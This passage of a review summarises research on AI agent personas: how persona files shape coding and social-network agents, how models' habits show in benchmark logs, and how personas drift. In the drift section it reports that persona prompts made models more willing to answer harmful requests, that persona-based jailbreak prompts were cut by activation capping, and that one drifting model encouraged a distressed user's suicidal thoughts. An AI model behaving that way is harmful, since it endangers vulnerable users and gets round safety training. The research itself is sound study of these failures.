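| Conscientiousness | 7 | 9 | 41 |
| Extraversion | 21 | 19 | 27 |
| Agreeableness | 12 | 7 | 40 |
| Neuroticism | 68 | 8 | 5 |

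For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the style mattered far more than the assigned trait. A rational style made the agent seem more conscientious, and an emotional one made it seem more agreeable. If the bicycle shop wants Wren to seem careful, the instruction "write in a rational style" may work better than "you have high conscientiousness".

For openness, role mattered more than the assigned trait in dialogues where the prompt specified no style, but the assigned trait mattered slightly more once dialogues in the other styles were included. Such percentages depend on the conditions researchers choose. Nagao and colleagues compared a high setting with no setting, and comparing high with low would probably have given the assigned trait a larger share.

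The effect of a trait also varied with the role. When GPT-5.2 played a salesperson, its profiles were very similar unless the prompt called for high neuroticism. An emotional style made a conscientious chat partner seem less conscientious, but it didn't do this to a conscientious salesperson or customer. The patterns in Japanese were broadly similar.

All of these results concern wording. The ratings came from a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no people rated the dialogues. A second model's ratings correlated strongly with Gemini's on neuroticism (.90) but much less on agreeableness (.50).

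### Coding agents with their habits written out

In *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026) gave 14 software developers three versions of an Amazon coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each developer used all three to make a piece of code easier to read without changing what it did. One version had no assigned personality. Another, "Cautious Guardian", had very high conscientiousness, fairly high neuroticism, and low openness and extraversion. The third, "Decision Builder", had fairly high openness and extraversion and low neuroticism.

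A researcher counted several behaviours in the transcripts. The averages were as follows:

| Behaviour | No personality | Cautious Guardian | Decision Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation steps | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Alternatives proposed | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 3.1 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Questions asked | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Statements about risk | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.7 |

These are large differences, but the prompts did more than name the traits. The file for Cautious Guardian contained instructions to provide four or five detailed validation steps, propose a single approach, point out uncertainties and ask clarifying questions. The file for Decision Builder contained instructions to provide two or three strategies and two or three validation steps. The counts mostly show that the agent followed these instructions.

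The instructions overrode the traits where the two conflicted. Garg and colleagues treated asking questions as a sign of extraversion, but the introverted Cautious Guardian, which had instructions to ask questions, asked the most. Despite its low neuroticism, Decision Builder made more statements about risk than the agent with no personality. Its instructions included identifying the main risks.

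For a developer, writing "check the calendar twice before confirming" in SOUL.md is likely to work better than writing "high conscientiousness" and relying on the model to infer the rest. But such an instruction covers only the calendar. To test the trait itself, the researchers would have needed an agent whose file contained only the five scores, or a task that involved conscientiousness in a way the file didn't mention.

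The changes went somewhat beyond tone, since proposing one approach instead of three gives the developer fewer options. However, the files mostly told the agent to list or suggest validation steps, so a higher count of these steps doesn't necessarily mean that it ran more checks. All 42 sessions ended with working code, which is reassuring about the side effects of a persona but also means that the results didn't differ by personality.

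The developers noticed the differences in caution and in the number of options, but not in proactivity, which was meant to reflect extraversion. Seven preferred Decision Builder, three preferred Cautious Guardian and one preferred the version without a personality. Four found Decision Builder's confidence reckless. The study covered only one type of task, so it can't show whether these habits would carry over to debugging or writing new features.

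### Simulated readers of true and false news

A fairer test of a trait is to give the model a profile and then ask for a judgement that the profile doesn't mention. In *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs*, Pratelli and Petrocchi (2025) did this with data from 336 Americans who had filled in a 30-item version of the BFI-2 and rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, half of them false. They created an agent for each person by putting that person's 30 answers in the prompt, and the agent rated the same headlines from 1 to 4.

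The main outcome was discernment, the average rating of the true headlines minus the average rating of the false ones. The table shows how discernment correlated with each trait among the people and among agents at a temperature of 0.2. In the descriptive format, the prompt gave the person's answers in words instead of numbers.

| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
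|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .35 | .12 | −.06 | .19 | −.02 |
| GPT-4o, numeric answers | .53 | .57 | .45 | .56 | −.59 |
| GPT-4o, descriptive answers | .50 | .55 | .35 | .49 | −.52 |
| GPT-3.5, numeric answers | .05 | .07 | .12 | .02 | .05 |
| GPT-3.5, descriptive answers | .19 | .11 | .23 | .21 | −.19 |

In GPT-4o's responses, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated with discernment in the same direction as in people, but much too strongly. Extraversion and emotional stability also correlated with discernment, although they had almost no correlation with it in people. All five correlations are of similar size, as if any generally favourable profile made someone good at spotting false news.

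Pratelli and Petrocchi also ran regressions that estimate the effect of each trait with the other four held constant. An extra point of openness was associated with 0.24 more discernment among people but only 0.14 more among the GPT-4o agents with numeric answers. The correlation was still higher among the agents, which implies that their discernment varied less for reasons other than personality. Real readers also differ in politics, knowledge and attention, while these agents differed only in their 30 answers.

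The regressions also largely explain the odd result for extraversion. Extraverted participants tended to be calmer and more conscientious, and agents given those traits showed better discernment. With the other traits held constant, extraversion had almost no effect on discernment in the agents (0.01) but reduced it in people (−0.13). Extraverted people were more likely to believe false headlines. GPT-4o's extraverted agents showed a weaker form of this tendency, but they also gave true headlines higher ratings, so their discernment barely changed.

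Here the profile affected judgements as well as wording, so persona prompts can change more than style. This effect still differs from having a trait that governs what an agent does. The prompt asked GPT-4o to answer as a particular person, and the model may have drawn on what it had learned about how such people respond to the news. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) raises the related concern that simulations may overweight well-documented characteristics and underweight others.

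Pratelli and Petrocchi report that assigning a profile changed the ratings of all 24 headlines compared with a model without one. This comparison is weak because the model without a profile supplied only one rating per headline, which the researchers turned into a distribution by adding random noise. The differences between agents with different profiles are better evidence because they don't depend on that step.

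Both sets of agents in the simulation only rated headlines. Finding out whether the agents that were good at spotting false news would also be careful about sharing it, or about checking a suspicious invoice, would require a second task with the same 336 profiles.

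## Records of agents at work

Researchers can also look for traits in logs of work that wasn't set up as a personality test. Zhao and colleagues used public records of 80 models to find out which habits belong to the models themselves. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 of their own agents on a live social network for a week and varied the personality file, the model or the operating rules.

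### Turning logs into measurements

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and sorted them into 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, web browsing, office work and customer dialogue. The agents did long jobs with real tools, but as tests rather than for real customers.

The researchers dropped runs that were too short or recorded only a result, and kept only models that had attempted at least two kinds of task. They then took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803 runs. This cap keeps large collections from dominating the sample. One benchmark supplied 65,915 of the collected runs but only 90 of those analysed. Even so, about half of the final sample came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a command line, so the results may describe command-line work better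 than email or bookings.

To measure what the agents did, the researchers had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each step and pick out up to three short quotes. It sorted each quote into one of ten groups from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), such as planning, reasoning, executing and reflection. The labels gave 211 "functional" features: how often each behaviour occurred, which behaviours shared a step, which followed which, and how early or late in the run they came. Another 107 features describe the agents' language. LIWC, a word-counting program that psychologists use, calculated the share of an agent's words that were, for instance, negations, polite words or forms of "we".

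The functional labels are the weakest part of the study. As a check, one person labelled 56 steps from eight runs, and agreement with the labelling model was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model labelled 22 of the steps as planning, while the person labelled 11. Later filters can't fix this, because a labeller that mistakes a certain phrase for a plan will make the same mistake in every run. The study gives stronger evidence that models differ in repeatable ways than that they differ in planning.

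### Subtracting the task and the harness

A model may seem to plan a lot only because its harness demands plans. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted the following equation to each feature:

*y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *e*.

Here *y* is the value of the feature in one run, *μ* is a baseline, *α* is the effect of the task, *β* is the effect of the harness, *γ* is the effect of the model, and *e* is the remainder. The researchers then subtracted the estimated *α* and *β* from every run and added back their average, which keeps the feature on its original scale.

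Suppose two models do the same kind of task, and planning makes up 35 percent of one model's labelled behaviour and 25 percent of the other's. If the first model's harness adds 10 percentage points more to planning than the second's, the two models get the same adjusted score. The equation needs the model term *γ*, even though the researchers don't subtract it. Without it, a harness used mostly with one talkative model would appear to make models talkative. The researchers also discarded any harness that had run only one model, because they couldn't separate the harness's effect from the model's.

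The equation assumes that a harness shifts every model's score by the same amount. If requiring plans adds 20 points to one model's score and nothing to another's, some of that difference will remain in the data and look like a trait.

### Three filters

A trait should recur, carry over to other tasks and distinguish one model from another. Zhao and colleagues turned each requirement into a numerical test.

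To test whether a feature recurred, they took every combination of model and task with at least five runs, split the runs randomly in half, and averaged the feature in each half. They then correlated the two sets of averages. Each half contains only half the data, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full average. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that when *n* is 2:

2*r* / (1 + *r*).

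If the halves correlate at .54, the corrected figure is 1.08/1.54, or about .70, which was the minimum accepted. Of the 318 features, 179 met that minimum.

The researchers next tested whether each feature was consistent across tasks. They correlated the models' averages for the feature on one task with their averages on another, and kept the feature if the mean correlation over all pairs of tasks was at least .30. This left 118 features, so about a third of those that were stable within a task did not carry over well enough to other tasks.

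Zhao and colleagues took their threshold of .30 from human studies of single occasions. Their figures are averages over several runs, which correlate more strongly than single measurements, so the threshold is more lenient than it looks. Many of the features were well above it, including the use of "we" (.71) and the share of planning (.52).

Finally, differences between models, rather than between runs of the same model, had to account for at least 10 percent of a feature's remaining variance. That left 79 features, 31 functional and 48 linguistic. For the share of planning, the figure was 24 percent, so one run provides little information about a model. The average of 30 runs, however, would have a reliability of about .90 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

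Results for people are similar on this measure, with 18 to 33 percent of the variance in their momentary Big Five states lying between individuals. But the comparison favors the models, because the researchers had already subtracted the effects of task and harness and removed the features on which models barely differed.

The share of behaviour labelled "evaluate", which is probably the closest feature to Wren's habit of checking the calendar twice, was among those that failed. Models may still differ in how much they check, since the label itself may be unreliable. The person and the labelling model agreed slightly less than expected by chance for this group.

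### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues ran separate factor analyses on the functional and linguistic features. The first two factors in the table are functional and the other four are linguistic.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States a plan at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
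| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its work, as in "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "no", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models score near the average |

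The factor names are broader than what the factors measure. A "responsible" model writes politely and collaboratively but may not finish the job, and a "talkative" model may not write at length.

The "planful" score also depends on what the log contains. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average, but OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of its reasoning models, so some of them may plan in text the researchers never saw. A shop that chose a model by this score might be choosing one whose planning is visible in the log.

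The two functional factors account for 78 percent of the variance in their features. Many of these features overlap by construction, so the high percentage doesn't necessarily mean the structure is simple. For example, a model that plans more will usually have higher figures for planning early, midway and late in a run.

Better evidence for the factors comes from repeating the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. The functional factors hardly changed, with congruence coefficients of at least .97. The linguistic factors were less stable, especially "absolutist". Its coefficient fell to .61 without the software engineering tasks, and no matching factor appeared without the dialogue tasks.

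Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, under slightly different names. If both entries are the same model, their scores should match, but they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on the first five factors and by 3.0 on "absolutist". Small gaps between models on the first five factors therefore deserve little weight, and even a large gap on "absolutist" could be an artefact.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) supports the general finding without using word counts or behaviour labels. The researchers calculated the probability that each of 100 models assigned to the actions in recorded runs. Models that assign high probability to the same actions sit close together on the resulting map. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, similarities in behaviour remained after the researchers controlled for success rate and model size, even between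 models from different families. So models probably have working habits that skill alone doesn't explain, although the map doesn't show whether any of those habits resembles conscientiousness.

The habits change between generations of models. Newer models tended to be more planful (a correlation of .42 with release date) and less "responsible" (−.68) and "energetic" (−.53). GPT-5.1 scored 2.65 standard deviations below average on "planful", and GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 above. Planful models also succeeded more often (.38), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly helps. It may, but newer models could also plan more and succeed more for separate reasons, and both explanations fit the correlation.

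### Do self-reports match the logs?

Zhao and colleagues paired four of the factors with plausible Big Five counterparts: "planful" and "deliberate" with conscientiousness, "responsible" with agreeableness, and "energetic" with extraversion. They then compared the factor scores with the models' questionnaire scores. "Energetic" correlated with extraversion at only .07, and "planful" with conscientiousness at .12. "Responsible" correlated with agreeableness in the wrong direction, at −.20. Across all 30 combinations of factor and trait, the correlations averaged .11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

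How much these figures rule out depends on the number of models behind them, which one can work out from the published *p*-values. A *p*-value corresponds to a test statistic *t*, and for a correlation

*n* = 2 + *t*²(1 − *r*²)/*r*².

For extraversion and "energetic", *r* is .07 and *p* is .58, so *t* is about 0.56 and *n* is about 65. The *p*-values for the other two correlations give the same *n*. Converting *r* with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converting the two results back gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −.18 to .31.

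The human benchmark of .30 is barely inside that interval, so a relation as strong as the human one is unlikely but not quite excluded. For "responsible" and agreeableness, the interval runs from −.42 to .05, which does exclude it. The correlations average .11 in size, almost exactly the .10 or so expected from 65 models if the questionnaire had no relation to behaviour.

But .30 is probably too demanding a benchmark for factors made of word counts. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022) pools 31 samples, with nearly 86,000 people in all, from studies that used LIWC to analyse language. The strongest correlations between single word categories and Big Five traits were .08 to .14 for self-reported traits and .18 to .39 for observer-rated traits. A correlation of .07 between extraversion and an energetic style would therefore not be strange in people either. The comparison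 isn't exact, because each factor combines many word categories and should be a somewhat better measure than any single category.

The models' questionnaire scores may also be too similar to correlate with anything. Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models made up only 3 percent of the variance in an adapted inventory. When scores span a narrow range, a correlation shrinks even if the underlying relation is unchanged. If the spread of a trait among models is a fraction *u* of its spread among people, a human correlation *r* becomes

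*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

With half the human spread in scores, a correlation of .30 falls to about .16, which a study of 65 models could easily miss. Response bias makes the correlation even harder to detect. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models' answers to a tendency to choose high or low numbers, and there is no obvious reason why a model that tends to choose high numbers should plan more. Reverse-scored statements fully cancel this bias only when a scale contains as many of them as normally scored statements.

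The weak correlations are good evidence that a shop can't use personality inventory scores to pick the most planful model for Wren, but these limitations make them much weaker evidence that models misdescribe themselves. The laboratory experiments are more informative on that point because they compared models' answers with their behaviour on tasks chosen for the purpose.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

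Zhao and colleagues studied the habits that remain after subtracting the average effect of the software around a model, while Wilson and colleagues deliberately changed some of that software. Wilson's agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running continuously, and posted on Moltbook, a network similar to Reddit whose members are AI agents. Each agent had about 400 sessions over the week, roughly one every 20 minutes.

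The control agent used OpenClaw's default settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others ran on the same model but had a different SOUL.md, the character file. Another four kept the default SOUL.md but ran on different models. The last four had different versions of AGENTS.md, the file of operating rules, which gave them more or less autonomy and turned their memory on or off. No agent was allowed to edit its own SOUL.md.

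The table gives the Big Five profiles that Wilson and colleagues assigned to the four characters, along with how the agents wrote. Neuroticism was low for all four. Disagreement is the number of phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" per 100 sentences.

| Agent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement |
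|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | High | High | Low | Low | 9.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Explainer | High | High | High | High | 261.5 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Contrarian | High | Medium | High | Low | 122.1 | 23.4 | 32.7 |
| Mirror | Medium | Medium | High | High | 84.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Control | – | – | – | – | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 |

Explainer wrote 28 times as much per post or comment as Oracle. The choice of model had a smaller but still considerable effect. With the default character, GPT-5.4 averaged 96 words, Qwen 3.6 Plus 144, Claude Sonnet 4.6 191 and Claude Opus 4.7 216. The four agents with different rules stayed between 66 and 93 words. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file influences an agent's behavior most strongly.

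That ranking depends on which files they happened to write. A milder Oracle would have produced a smaller spread, and the model might have ranked first. Each setting also had only one agent, so chance could explain why Mirror wrote slightly less than the control, though it can't plausibly explain a 28-fold difference.

### Traits or obedience?

Oracle's SOUL.md contains the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and an instruction never to ask questions. Explainer's file has instructions to give complete answers with examples and to use headers or numbered steps in long responses. Any model that follows instructions would therefore be expected to produce the two most striking results, Oracle's nine-word comments and its lack of questions. Wilson and colleagues say that the personality file "directly encodes desired output style".

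The files don't contain the Big Five profiles, which are the researchers' approximate descriptions of the characters. The profiles predict the results badly. Mirror is high in extraversion, which might be expected to make it write more, but it wrote less than the control. Contrarian and Oracle are both low in agreeableness, but Contrarian disagreed the most and Oracle the least. The labels are also uncertain, since a second set, based on the Myers-Briggs test, describes Mirror as introverted.

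The written instructions explain these results much better. Contrarian's file is about challenging popular opinions, while Oracle's tells it to make short statements without explaining them, so it has little reason to use "however". A shop that gave Wren a "low agreeableness" profile could get either kind of agent, depending on the accompanying text.

Instructions don't explain all of the agents' habits, however. Contrarian asked the most questions of all 13 agents and used the most hedging phrases, such as "maybe" and "I think". Its file doesn't tell it to do either, and describes the character as "intellectually confident". The closest the file comes is a line about getting curious when others push back. The character description seems to have affected habits it didn't mention, which is what a developer hopes for from a personality setting. But nobody would have predicted the hedging from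 the assigned profile of high extraversion and low neuroticism.

The agents also did not follow every instruction about length. The rules for the two low-autonomy agents, Ghost and Sentinel, included a preference for short, measured responses. Ghost and Sentinel averaged 93 and 85 words, while the two high-autonomy agents, which had no such rule, averaged 89 and 66. Ghost's rules also discouraged it from joining new communities without careful thought, but it took part in 11, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suspect that Ghost, which had no memory, formed no attachment to particular communities, but Drifter also had no memory and took part in only five.

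The difference may be due to how prominent the text was. Oracle's preference for brevity was central to a short file, whereas the rule for Ghost and Sentinel was one line near the end of a very long file. The scheduled prompt also told the agents with special characters to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", so each session began with a reminder to stay in character. An instruction to check the calendar twice might work better in Wren's SOUL.md, or in the prompt that starts each session, than at the bottom of a long list of rules.

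How often an agent posts is even weaker evidence of its personality. *Form Without Function*, a study of Moltbook, explains that an OpenClaw agent normally visits the site because a scheduler starts it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist.

According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the agents get no reward for taking part. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the shared checklist told every agent to comment on posts in every session, but Oracle's file asked for one post or comment per long session. An outgoing agent and a withdrawn one could therefore post equally often if both followed the checklist, and an agent may be busy on such a site because of its schedule rather than its personality.

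### A model's habits and an assigned character

One study traces behaviour to the model and the other mainly to a text file, but both can be right because they measured different things. Zhao and colleagues estimated what a model tends to do across many tasks after removing the average influence of the harness, including its standard prompts. Wilson and colleagues mostly held the model fixed and measured how far a character description could change its behaviour on one website.

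In the Moltbook data, both the model and the assigned character affected how much agents wrote. With the default character, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the benchmark logs also contain differences of this kind between models. The Oracle file cut Gemini's average from 92 words to 9.

The experiment can't show how long Opus 4.7's comments would be with the Oracle file, because all four special characters ran on the same model. If the file removes a fixed number of words, about 83, Opus would still write around 133 per comment, which hardly fits a character that prefers a single sentence. If the file cuts length to a tenth, Opus would write about 22 words. Opus might also follow the instruction more closely than Gemini does and write nine. Wilson and colleagues propose combining characters with models in a later study.

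## Whether an assigned character lasts through long use

On Moltbook, the agents with special characters began every session with a reminder to stay in character. An agent that spends hours on one task, or months working from its own notes, may get no such reminder.

Persona drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned character, gradually or suddenly. If the underlying model stays the same, drift has to come from the text the model receives. The conversation history can grow until it influences the model more than the persona prompt does, the harness can fail to send that prompt, or the memory store can fill with notes that steer the agent towards different behaviour.

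### Character in long conversations

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. Some conversations were interviews about the character, while others consisted of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers interviewed the model with questions from the Big Five Inventory at ten points in each conversation, from start to end, and had another model score the replies.

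As the conversations went on, the scores moved away from the character's profile and towards those of the same model without a persona. They moved further in conversations made up of requests. The persona prompt stayed in the model's context throughout, and no conversation filled more than about three quarters of the context window.

At first, models with a persona followed general instructions less well and were more willing to answer harmful requests than models without one. Both differences shrank as the persona faded.

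*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a common explanation for drift, which is that attention to the persona prompt decays. A 300-word prompt makes up 10 percent of a 3,000-word context but only 0.5 percent of a 60,000-word one, so later text may come to outweigh it. However, drift can start early. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Length also can't fully explain drift, because the character faded less in the interviews, even though they too ran for over 100 rounds.

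An agent's self-description can stay the same while the way it talks changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, personas with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model talked for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple, neutral questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a questionnaire about its own symptoms, and three judge models rated what it had said on the same scale, from 0 to 36.

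Between turns 6 and 18, self-reports for the strong-symptom persona rose by 0.2 points, while the judges' ratings fell by 3.5. For the moderate persona, self-reports did not change and ratings fell by 2.4. The judges read the whole conversation up to each point, so their ratings at turn 18 still reflected the early turns. Ratings of the last turns alone might have fallen further. The judges also agreed with each other less as the conversations got longer, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

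The self-reports may have stayed steady because the models were repeating their persona prompts. Big Five scores did change in *Persistent Personas?*, which used much longer conversations and had the models answer interview questions in their own words. Those open-ended answers may have revealed more of the change.

Events in a conversation can also shift Big Five self-reports. For *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the 44-item inventory to 100 personas on each of 11 models. They then told each persona about a life event, such as a promotion or a divorce, asked it to reflect, and gave the inventory again. Scores changed more than they did on a simple retest, and in further tests with eight models, the change persisted after three unrelated exchanges.

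The changes depended little on the particular event, though. Traits changed about as often where human studies find no clear direction of change as where they find one. The new scores also had only a limited relation to the personas' choices in concrete scenarios, and that relation varied by model. An upsetting email in Wren's transcript might therefore change how Wren describes itself for a while without affecting how it handles bookings.

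### The character that models fall back on

When an assigned character fades, models tend to return to the default assistant, the helpful character that developers train into them. *The Assistant Axis* describes how this character appears in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers had each model play 275 roles, averaged its activations for each role, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

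The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end, but well away from the extremes on the other leading directions. The researchers defined the assistant axis as

*v* = *d* − *r*,

where *d* is the average activation of the default assistant and *r* is the average over the roles that the model fully played. Projecting new activations onto *v* shows how close the model is to its default character.

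The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. The assistant end of the axis included "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm", and the other end included "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". The traits at the assistant end resemble the careful, emotionally stable profile that many models show on personality inventories. Part of this profile seems to predate assistant training. When the researchers added the axis to the activations of base models, the models' self-descriptions became more agreeable, with terms such as "friendly" and "kind".

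Models can also drift from the default assistant without a persona prompt. The researchers simulated 100 such conversations, of up to 15 turns, on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing, but moved much further from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Position therefore seems to depend more on the current message than on gradual drift over the conversation, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

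Companion apps are especially prone to this drift because their users often talk about emotional problems. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, July 2026), cited in *RealCompanion* (2026), evaluates companions for persona collapse over long use. A companion could drift from its assigned character toward the default assistant, or away from both.

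One remedy is activation capping, which stops the activations *h* from going too far in the non-assistant direction:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here *v* has length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position on the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2*v* and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. But it holds a model near the default assistant, so it would probably weaken an unusual assigned character.

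### Drift in long coding sessions

Coding agents often work for far more than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, first released in May 2026, Ding, Yu and colleagues studied 57 real sessions that 29 people donated from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. They used one session, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, to compare 23 models from ten organisations.

At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed any preference could get a 3, and one that enthusiastically chose Python could get a 0.

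The researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and calculated

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It appeared in models from more than one developer, and in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The filler was as long as the session, so length alone can't explain the gap.

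A small gap doesn't always mean that a model kept to the assistant style. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler. It already expressed preferences freely, so its score had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of a stable model, with a gap of −0.03 and scores above 2.6 in both conditions.

Drift began early, almost at once in some models and after tens of steps in others, though one model hardly changed. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. This does not fit well with the idea that an assigned character fades gradually.

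Summarising the conversation didn't reliably reset the drift. When a transcript gets too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only 0.03 points. Shuffled text from real sessions, and text from unrelated sessions, shifted the models' style about as much as the original session did. Almost any real coding work seems to have this effect, and a summary of coding work still exposes the model to it.

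A short reminder worked better. It stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a correctly formatted command. It raised scores close to the maximum in nearly all models. However, the reminder nearly gives away the right answer to a question about favourite languages, and it also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted. On new formatting tasks, it worked no better than a similar message that didn't mention the assistant's character.

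Caution is also needed because all 23 models read a transcript of Claude's work, not their own, so some may have been imitating Claude's style. In the larger test on all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of only 0.165 points. Scores from five judge models differed even on the direction of the gap, and their combined estimate of it was about 1 percent of the scale. The scores were more consistent on which models drifted more. Counts of hedging and expressive phrases, which need no judge, also showed a change of style in the main session. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, and GPT-6 had almost none.

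*The Assistant Axis* found that coding kept models close to their default. The apparent conflict with Ding and colleagues' results may arise because that study measured activations while models answered coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after the work. An agent could stay businesslike about code and still answer more freely when asked what it likes.

### The agent that stopped speaking as Paul

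A personal agent called Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw, and its harness regularly woke it with automated "heartbeat" checks. In February 2026, it greeted its user with a reply that referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message the user on Discord, where they were talking. The user contradicted it, and its next reply sounded like Paul again.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the failure to a software fault, after first suspecting that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. The harness sent the persona prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a test session, the system prompt (the instructions that the harness places ahead of the conversation) shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed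 intact. With the persona prompt present on every turn, the failure did not occur in any of 46 tests, including an exact replay of the incident.

Fraile Navarro then deliberately reproduced the fault. Each session had 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a message from the user. A failure meant the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise the Discord channel, or replied with the code meant for heartbeats. The table also includes his follow-up experiments.

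| Persona prompt | Preceding exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent on every turn | 1–15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 failed |
| Missing on resumed turns | 1–15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| Missing on resumed turns | Human conversation rich in references to the persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Restored for the user's message | Heartbeat without the persona prompt | 10 of 10 recovered |

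All ten sessions failed after a single heartbeat, and 15 heartbeats had no greater effect. With the human conversation, the persona could last at least one turn without the prompt. The heartbeat differed from that conversation in being automated and in containing so little about Paul, so it isn't clear which difference caused the failures.

Fraile Navarro distinguishes a persona that is represented from one that is enacted. The persona Paul was represented as long as the transcript contained information about him, but he was enacted only when the model spoke as Paul, using "I" to mean Paul.

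An agent can seem to recover without returning to its persona. After a failure, the user's correction restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. Fraile Navarro asked agents that had outwardly recovered, including some from a larger repeat of the test, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had the persona prompt throughout. Most of the other recovered agents called themselves Claude. These counts use categories that he revised after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names. Under the original categories, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

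Even the outward failure, treating Paul as someone else, depended on how the user spoke. When the user's greeting didn't contain the name Paul, none of ten agents without the persona prompt did this, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked. A normal conversation is therefore weak evidence that the persona prompt is still in use.

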